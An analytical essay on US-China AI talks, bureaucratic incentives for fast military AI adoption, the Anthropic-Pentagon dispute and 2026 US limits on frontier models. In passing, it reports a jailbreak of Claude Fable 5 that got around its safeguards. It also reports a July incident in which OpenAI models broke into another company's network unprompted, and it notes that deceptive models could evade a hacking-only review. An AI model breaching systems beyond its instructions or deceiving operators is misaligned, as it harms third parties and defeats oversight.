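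In one exercise, an AI-guided weapon kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" by mistake. The players found that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already shown how it tested its weapons. According to a former American official, this persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles weren't enough. The talks could also go badly, as when a Chinese official suggested that a 75% safety level would do and the Americans couldn't tell whether he was joking.

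Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. In a Foreign Affairs article that October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person. Kissinger died the next month. Eric Schmidt, who had written two books on AI with him, has kept calling for cooperation with China, including at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Schmidt also chaired the commission that told Washington to move fast and co-wrote the MAIM proposal, so he evidently sees no conflict between competing with China and talking to it. The channel doesn't appear to have published any joint text.

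### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Supporters of Track II dialogues often cite this as the dialogues' main success.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Schmidt's commission advises Washington to make this commitment and to seek the same from China and Russia |
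| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France make it publicly |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to start official AI talks but make no nuclear pledge |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both of the dialogue's teams think humans must control the final decision |
| May 2024 | A State Department official asks China and Russia to match the commitment; official AI talks follow in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The dialogue's glossary comes out |
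| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum on AI repeats the American position |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the statement in Lima |

Kahl said in January 2025 that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary." That is unlikely, because Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported the teams' agreement four months before the glossary appeared.

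Chinese participants have claimed less influence for the unofficial dialogues. In the Tsinghua report, Sun Chenghao describes the Geneva talks and then the Lima statement without crediting the unofficial dialogue, and calls Track II a "supplementary channel."

The evidence linking the experts' agreement to the official one is circumstantial. The experts agreed first, in similar words, and some of them knew the officials involved. But the American government had held this position since at least 2022, so any influence must have been on Beijing, whose decision-making is harder for outsiders to see. China had resisted for months before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and American diplomats were pressing it directly. The dialogue may well have reassured Chinese officials that the wording wasn't a trap. Showing that it did more would require a draft that passed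 from the experts to the Chinese government, or an account from a Chinese official who changed position because of the dialogue, and neither seems to be public.

The statement also required little of either country. In the American glossary, meaningful human control requires an informed decision by the operator, enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon. The presidents adopted none of these conditions, so a leader could approve a launch because an unreliable AI system reported an attack and still keep the pledge.

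### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of such talks often point to the Pugwash conferences. These began in 1957, when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Kissinger attended some later meetings as a Harvard professor.

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists in unofficial talks proposed sealed seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. The idea reached Nikita Khrushchev, who offered to accept a few stations, but the governments couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests.

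They probably had more influence on missile defense. American scientists spent years telling Soviet colleagues that defenses would drive the other side to build more missiles. When the American defense secretary made this argument in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it, but five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defenses. Historians who studied Soviet sources found that scientists had helped carry the argument to the leadership, though cost and doubts about whether the defenses worked also mattered.

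On that timetable, the influence of the AI dialogues may not be clear until the 2040s, and AI is developing too fast for governments to wait that long. The comparison is also weaker because both governments owned their nuclear weapons and could give them up by treaty, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

Unofficial contacts have occasionally gained access to closed sites. In 1986 an American environmental group arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, something official negotiators had failed to achieve. A similar experiment at one Chinese and one American data center could show whether AI inspections are workable before either government has to commit to them.

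### The official talks

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The two governments didn't hold a second round while Biden was president.

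Trump and Xi revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, and China's commerce ministry counted the discussion as the dialogue's first round. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

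The presidents described their positions very differently that week. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always stay under human control. They then agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

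The American and Chinese statements use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence." But the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

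Bessent described the pledge in at least two ways in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes," which could rule out defenses that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react. He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," which would change almost nothing, because people already make the decision to start a war. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI in general but no military pledge.

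The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. As of early December, neither government appears to have done so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even so, the channel could be valuable. In RAND's game about a rogue AI, all four groups of players wished such a channel had existed before the attack. But nothing the two governments have announced would slow frontier AI development. Bessent said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

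### Objections to the talks

A Track II dialogue needs people whose government listens to them, which is why the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were useful. Some Americans still doubt the value of talking to Chinese experts who can't contradict their government. Tsinghua is a state university, and its experts would risk their careers by breaking with the Communist Party in public, so they are poor guides to independent Chinese opinion. The American participants aren't wholly independent either, since some brief the Pentagon before and after they meet.

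The talks also help Beijing gather information. A former American official who took part in the Thailand round assumes that every meeting includes someone whose job is to collect it. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted Beijing to hear their views and a Chinese intelligence report would deliver them faster. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that other former officials replied that Washington also learns about China's progress and weaknesses. These are good replies for talks about weapon safety, because Americans are safer if Chinese weapons don't misfire. They would be less convincing if lab scientists discussed how to test for dangerous AI abilities, since the same knowledge can help someone build them.

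Another worry is that dialogue takes the place of policy. It may have made inaction at home easier, because a president who wants to avoid regulating AI companies can cite talks with China as proof that he takes the risks seriously. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but remained reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Dialogue hasn't weakened chip controls, which the Commerce Department tightened three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Participants in the unofficial dialogues can fairly answer that they kept talking when the governments wouldn't, and that Trump had rejected a slowdown before his own dialogue began.

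The American participants may also have lost much of their influence. Kahl's political colleagues left the Pentagon in January 2025, and the Trump administration handles AI talks through the Treasury. Some of the experts' ideas have still reached the official agenda. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. By November, Bessent was describing plans for both. Xiao doesn't deserve much of the credit, because Amodei and Altman had also asked for incident reporting at the UN Security Council in September.

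Another problem, according to a commentary on the website China-US Focus, is that most participants in these dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, and few come from the AI industry. This hardly matters for talks about weapons, but an agreement to slow frontier AI would need people who know how the labs train their models and could spot a loophole. Many of those people work for companies that would have to slow down.

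## Why defense and intelligence agencies push for faster AI

The security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed in 2026 were more cautious about AI than the policies their agencies were carrying out. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner called this a "gap between judgment and action." They thought the practitioners had largely reached the right conclusion but had not gotten their institutions to act on it.

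Part of the gap probably comes from the survey's sample. But a gap could exist even if every official held the same private view, because their jobs can reward them for moving faster than they would choose to.

### Where officials sit

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, offered two alternatives to the usual picture of a government as one person choosing the best way to reach a goal. A government's actions can also result from large organizations following their routines, or from bargaining among officials who want different things. Allison popularized the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that the positions officials take depend on the jobs they hold.

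Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that agencies protect their budgets, their autonomy and their "essence," the work their leaders think they exist to do. Air Force leaders of the 1950s, many of them bomber pilots, were slow to embrace long-range missiles, which needed no pilots. The theory therefore predicts that agencies will want AI that helps with their essential work and stays under their control, not that they will want every new technology.

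### Named rivals, worst cases and blame

The Pentagon has measured itself mainly against China since 2018, so an office that can connect its project to China has a stronger case for money and attention. No large security agency's main mission is to prevent loss of control of AI. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that people inside the administration answered the AI workers' call for a slowdown by asking, "What about China?" The best evidence that an organization's mission affects its advice comes from 2024, when a nonproliferation office paid for a plan to limit AI and a commission on competition with China proposed a race.

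Military planners also prepare for what a rival could do, because its intentions can change faster than its weapons. This guards against preparing too little, but it also favors high estimates of the rival's abilities. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's work on the Soviet Union. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect American submarines, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway.

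CIA Director John Ratcliffe recently compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons." Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that China seemed more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons, but a planner who must assume the worst can't rely on that. Such worst-case planning favors speed, but planners could apply it just as well to an AI system that nobody can shut down, which would call for restraint.

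Blame may explain why officials usually give more weight to the risk of a surprise from China than to the risk of an accident with their own AI. Suppose that moving more slowly would raise the chance of a damaging surprise by 2 percentage points and lower the chance of an equally damaging accident by 4. The country would be better off moving slowly. But if the official in charge would take 90% of the blame for a surprise and only 30% for an accident, with the vendor, testers and operators sharing the rest, moving slowly would add 1.8 units of expected blame and remove 1.2. The official would therefore do better by moving fast.

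Those numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the imbalance. Admiral Husband Kimmel lost command of the Pacific Fleet within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it is hard to name a commander who lost a post for overestimating an enemy. Intelligence agencies did face severe criticism for overstating Iraq's weapons programs, but only after a war and a long search that found no stockpiles.

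Officials may also treat an accident during rapid adoption of technology as a reason to buy more of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in February 2026. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't share information. AI is now supposed to close those gaps, and it might, since software that found the note could have saved the children.

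### Money, careers and secrecy

Congress gives agencies money for fixed periods, and managers who don't commit it in time can lose it. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that federal agencies spent about five times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they bought then were of lower quality. Military careers may also encourage haste. Officers usually change jobs every two or three years, so they may have to field a system quickly to get credit for it, and they may have moved on before its faults appear.

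There is little evidence on whether officials' careers depend on how quickly they adopt AI. Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to track speed but not errors, and a Pentagon official defended the department's agility to the New York Times by saying that it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects and has said nothing about their status. If careers depended closely on such deadlines, someone should have been penalized for missing this one, but no one has been publicly.

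Secrecy mainly helps the people who decide what to release. The NSA's tests of whether Anthropic's Mythos could break into foreign networks became public only because current and former officials talked about them, and outside experts can't check the results. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet, and one executive who thought it made no sense to exempt open models from the government's new review of frontier AI wouldn't be named for fear of angering officials. Secrecy could equally protect a decision to slow down, so it strengthens whichever policy the leadership already prefers.

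### Vendors and the revolving door

AI companies replace their models every few months and eventually stop supporting the old ones, whereas a tank stays much as it was when the Army tested it. An agency may therefore have to accept a new model before it understands the last one, which gives vendors a good deal of control over when it upgrades. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. That made it less dependent on any one company but gave it more models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

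Officials also move between agencies and companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board four months after he left the NSA, and Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four current and former technology executives, including the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Defense contractors have long hired former officials. The Government Accountability Office found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 senior and acquisition officials in 2019 who had recently left government.

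When AI companies hire former officials, the companies gain advice and contacts, and the officials gain better-paid work. Officials who hope for such a job may go easy on likely employers. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found something like this among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Nobody has shown the same for AI contracts. Nakasone joined the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, so his appointment may have added some caution inside the company. Former officials at Anthropic work for a company that wants frontier AI development paced.

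### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use."

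On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on February 26, and Hegseth announced the next day that he would exclude Anthropic. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs these events from the court's opinion.

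The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who would decide how the military could use Claude. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." This is the concern for autonomy that Halperin described.

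Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited the risk of depending on Anthropic. He wrote in a memorandum that the company could change Claude's guardrails and weights. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael said raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch." On September 25, two of three appeals judges sided with the Pentagon. They reasoned that Anthropic didn't need a switch because it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't rely on AI "trapped in amber" without updates.

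The Pentagon's conduct fits a fight over control somewhat better than a fear of sabotage. It barred contractors from using Anthropic as a supplier but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces were using Claude at the time to help choose targets in Iran. In a parallel case in California, government lawyers said the designation at issue there wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In the Pentagon's defense, an orderly replacement takes time, and Michael mainly feared that Claude would stop working at a bad moment, which matters less for code it has already written.

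The courts disagreed about whether Hegseth was punishing a critic. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The appeals judges, who were reviewing a designation under a different law, noted that the Pentagon took no action against Anthropic in 2024 or 2025, when the company was already advocating limits on AI, and included it in a large AI contract in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the new contract term. That timing is good evidence that the contract dispute mattered most, though Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" suggests it wasn't his only grievance.

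In mid-July the Air Force sent large contractors a letter telling them to remove Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. It was probably carrying out an existing order, because the Pentagon's chief information officer had set a 180-day limit in March that ran out on September 2. The New York Times reported that within a month the contractors learned they could disregard the letter for the time being.

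NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems. A recently departed senior official said that ending its use would have been "unilateral disarmament." The Times didn't report that this argument caused the suspension, and the NSA had been allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the disagreement was between offices under the same secretary.

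| Who | What they did | Likely incentive | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth and his staff | Demanded all lawful uses, then excluded Anthropic | Control over operations | Fear that Claude would fail during one |
| The Air Force | Ordered contractors to remove Anthropic products | Obeying a department deadline | Its own distrust of the company |
| NSA officials | Argued for keeping Mythos | The agency's mission of finding flaws and spying on foreign networks | Mythos may have been the best tool for the country as a whole |
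| Anthropic | Refused the contract term | Its founding purpose and its reputation | Doubt that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons |

Anthropic told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so immediate profit doesn't explain its refusal. But refusing may have helped it keep employees and customers who cared about the limits.

Most former officials who intervened in the case supported Anthropic. On October 20, seventeen of them, including Susan Rice, Jake Sullivan and former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the full appeals court to rehear it. They warned that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor, and said the Pentagon hadn't explained why it should have a tool for mass domestic surveillance. Former CIA director Leon Panetta also asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security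 Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. These officials were defending a company's right to limit how the government uses its product, and they could still want that product to improve as fast as possible.

Hegseth was willing to give up a leading model to keep control over how the military uses AI, even though his strategy put speed first. NSA officials wanted to keep the model because it helped them do their job. Neither office was asking for slower frontier AI, but the theory predicts both choices better than it predicts a simple preference for speed.

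### Incentives to go slowly

Commanders have strong reasons to want reliable AI, since a weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill their own troops. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation to meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new models is self-defeating, because operators stop using systems they don't trust.

Procurement slows the adoption of new technology even when nobody wants a delay. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major weapons programs took nearly 12 years on average to deliver even a first version. Software is usually faster, but offices still need contracts, security approvals and trained users.

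Testers and lawyers can stop some programs outright. Federal law generally keeps a major weapons program out of full production until it completes operational testing, and Pentagon rules require lawyers to review new weapons. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive the testing law, because it is a statute. But a general-purpose model bought by subscription usually isn't a major weapons program, so that law may never apply to it.

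Speed also has more defenders inside the government than reliability and control do. The June memorandum made reliable and controllable AI one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it didn't put an office in charge of this or direct money to it. Rapid deployment got a deadline, so an official who misses it has clearly failed, while no particular official has failed if work on reliability and control falls behind.

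All these restraints apply to how the government uses AI, and they barely affect how fast companies develop it. The $200 million AI contract that included Anthropic in 2025 was worth about 2% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Agencies probably influence the pace of frontier AI more by telling the president and Congress that a slowdown would help China than by buying AI.

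### Whether officials favor speed because they are right

Officials may favor speed because the argument for it is sound. An incentive to believe something doesn't make it false, and critics of speed have employers and funders too. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison's approach overstated bureaucrats' influence, because presidents choose who runs the agencies and can overrule them. Biden's and Trump's appointees ran the same agencies but treated safeguards quite differently, which supports Krasner's objection. Shared incentives or a sound argument could explain why both administrations wanted rapid adoption.

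The armed forces regularly move officers between jobs, so researchers could use these moves to test the two explanations. They could ask the same officers in confidence about speed and safety before and after a move into procurement, testing or intelligence. If the officers' answers changed with their jobs, incentives would be the better explanation. The researchers would need to allow for what officers learn in a new post, perhaps by giving everyone the same briefing first.

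Another test of officials' reasons is whether they change their minds when the facts change. The case for speed depends on how long the American lead is and whether safeguards keep up, so people who accept it for good reasons should become more willing to slow down if the lead grows or accidents multiply. Trump rejected a slowdown while boasting of a large lead, and the Pentagon's leaders sounded much the same after the summer's incidents as before. But the administration did respond to new dangers without slowing development. In August it told the leading labs that it would review their new models for dangerous abilities.

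Internal records would be better evidence than speeches of why officials push for faster AI. If the records show that officials worked out the downsides of a slower option and rejected it for stated reasons, the argument for speed probably mattered. Habit and incentives probably mattered more than the argument if nobody ever wrote down a slower option.

As a rough test, if officials support faster AI because of their jobs, their support should weaken after they leave office. Condoleezza Rice still wants to win the race 17 years after leaving government, and Sullivan was worried enough about AI's risks to start talks with China while in office. Neither case fits the incentive explanation especially well, though former officials may keep beliefs they adopted because of their jobs.

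## When security agencies have restricted AI themselves

The administration had already put some limits on American AI companies when it rejected a slowdown in September, and it has since added more. In 2026 it set up a review of frontier models, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, persuaded OpenAI to limit a release and asked several labs to stop one kind of research. These actions are a useful check on speeches and surveys because they delayed American companies and cost them money.

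### The June executive order

President Trump's advisers argued for weeks about how long the government should have to examine a new model. A draft from May gave it 90 days, but Trump canceled the signing ceremony. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed the cancellation to concern that the draft would make the United States less competitive with China. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows 30 days.

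The order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, sets up a review with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures how well a model can hack, using a classified benchmark. The agency's director decides whether the model is skilled enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
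3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can repair their own systems early.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait considerably longer.

Trump issued the order under his general powers as president, and it says it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." According to Just Security, the order couldn't lawfully have created one, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model. But it can't stop the NSA from maintaining the benchmark, and Breaking Defense (2026) concluded that "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight." The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary steps as obligations.

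The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that deceived its operators but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described this as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes giving AI human values, to AI security, which includes protecting it from attack. It also noted that the order provided no new money.

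The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Only selected customers could use Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

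On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, relayed in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses.

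American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to foreigners in California as well as in China, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

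Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the danger to be a "jailbreak" that officials had learned about. This way around the model's safeguards consisted mostly of asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic had a lot to lose, and outsiders can't check its account without the government's evidence.

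Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

On June 26 the department let a small group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised, among other things, to look actively for security problems, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Lutnick's public explanation, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to "diversion risks," the usual export-control term for the danger that a product will reach the wrong users. Lutnick also said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He seems to have meant that the product should serve the country, which isn't how AI researchers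 use the word.

The Pentagon was already trying to exclude Anthropic over its contract terms, so the order may have been partly a punishment. The quick settlement is some evidence against this, as is the government's request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute. But Anthropic received an order and a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI thought cooperation was the best way to reach a wider release, but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default." The danger was presumably hacking, the only ability the June order tells the NSA to measure.

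No public order required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence for that view, because a "voluntary" process produced much the same result as a license would have.

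### The pause in cryptography research

Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and state secrets depends on mathematical problems with no known quick solution. AI is now good enough at mathematics to threaten some of this encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making progress much faster than expected. They hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

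The NSA asked the companies to stop AI-powered cryptography research. According to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic has held back such research since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI has also paused. These details come from two unnamed people, and VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

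On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to stronger encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks (Anthropic, 2026).

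The companies had reportedly accepted a pause, but their public statement doesn't mention one. It even cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The NSA is considering further rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

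The NSA has tried to control cryptography research before. In 1978, at the agency's request, the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but dropped it within months after academics protested. Many researchers later agreed to let the agency see their papers before publication, though they could ignore its advice. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption but largely gave up, partly because foreigners could write the software themselves.

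Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects the new effort to fail for the same reason. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Sam Altman disagreed. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of work and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If China can do this research as fast as American labs, a complete two-month stop would erase about two-thirds of that lead in cryptography. Fear of losing the lead was a main objection to Amodei's call for pacing, but the NSA was willing to risk some of it here, perhaps because a leaked discovery could do more harm than a delayed one.

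The NSA's motives are hard to judge, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) centers on whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it had a reason to keep others from finding them. But if it had only wanted to keep using the flaws, it would have stayed quiet. Instead, it has urged the owners of classified systems to replace their encryption quickly, and its warning prompted companies such as Google to do the same.

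### Nuclear launch and other narrow limits

Officials who disagree about frontier AI mostly agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In April 2023 three Democrats, including Don Beyer, and one Republican introduced a bill to bar federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control. The bill did not pass, but in December 2024 Congress put a related policy into the annual defense law, under which AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That law remains in force. The framework accompanying Biden's AI memorandum contained a similar ban, but Trump replaced the memorandum.

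The limit is widely accepted partly because it requires the armed forces to give up little. Commanders want tight control of their nuclear weapons whatever China does, and the limit doesn't restrict which models companies can train.

Advice from machines is harder to limit. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president with only minutes to decide might find it harder to overrule an AI system that was usually right. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing" a president's nuclear decisions as well as to carrying them out. The promise covers more than the launch order but does not specify how much a human has to check.

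### What agencies have and haven't acted on

The nuclear rule limits the government's own use of AI, while the four actions of 2026 restrained companies or prepared the government to restrain them.

| Action | Legal force | Danger | What it restricted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for companies | Hacking | Timing of a release | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
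| Letter to Anthropic | Binding, with penalties | Hacking after a jailbreak | Use of two finished models | 18 days |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | None made public | Presumably hacking | Who could use a new model at first | Temporary |
| Request on cryptography | None made public | Code-breaking and theft of the findings | Research | Since October at Anthropic |

In each case, officials acted on a specific ability that could soon damage important computer systems or expose secrets. On June 22 intelligence agencies gave a similar warning about AI-powered attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). None of the four actions addressed AI escaping human control or limited how fast AI as a whole could advance.

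July's incident is the best test of whether loss of control would lead officials to act. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network without being instructed to, which was far more alarming than a jailbreak that turned up known flaws. Yet the government doesn't appear to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. It may have seen no need, because OpenAI had already deactivated the model, but it could have asked the other labs that were building similar agents to wait.

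Secrecy makes the pattern less certain. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, but he doesn't say why. Some of these decisions could have been about keeping control of the models. Limits on hacking also reduce the damage an escaped agent could do, even if officials impose them for other reasons.

The cryptography pause comes closest to what supporters of pacing want, because it stops research before a finished product exists. But it covers only one subject, and the labs can move their researchers and compute to other work. The three release measures slowed development even less, since a company could still use a new model internally.

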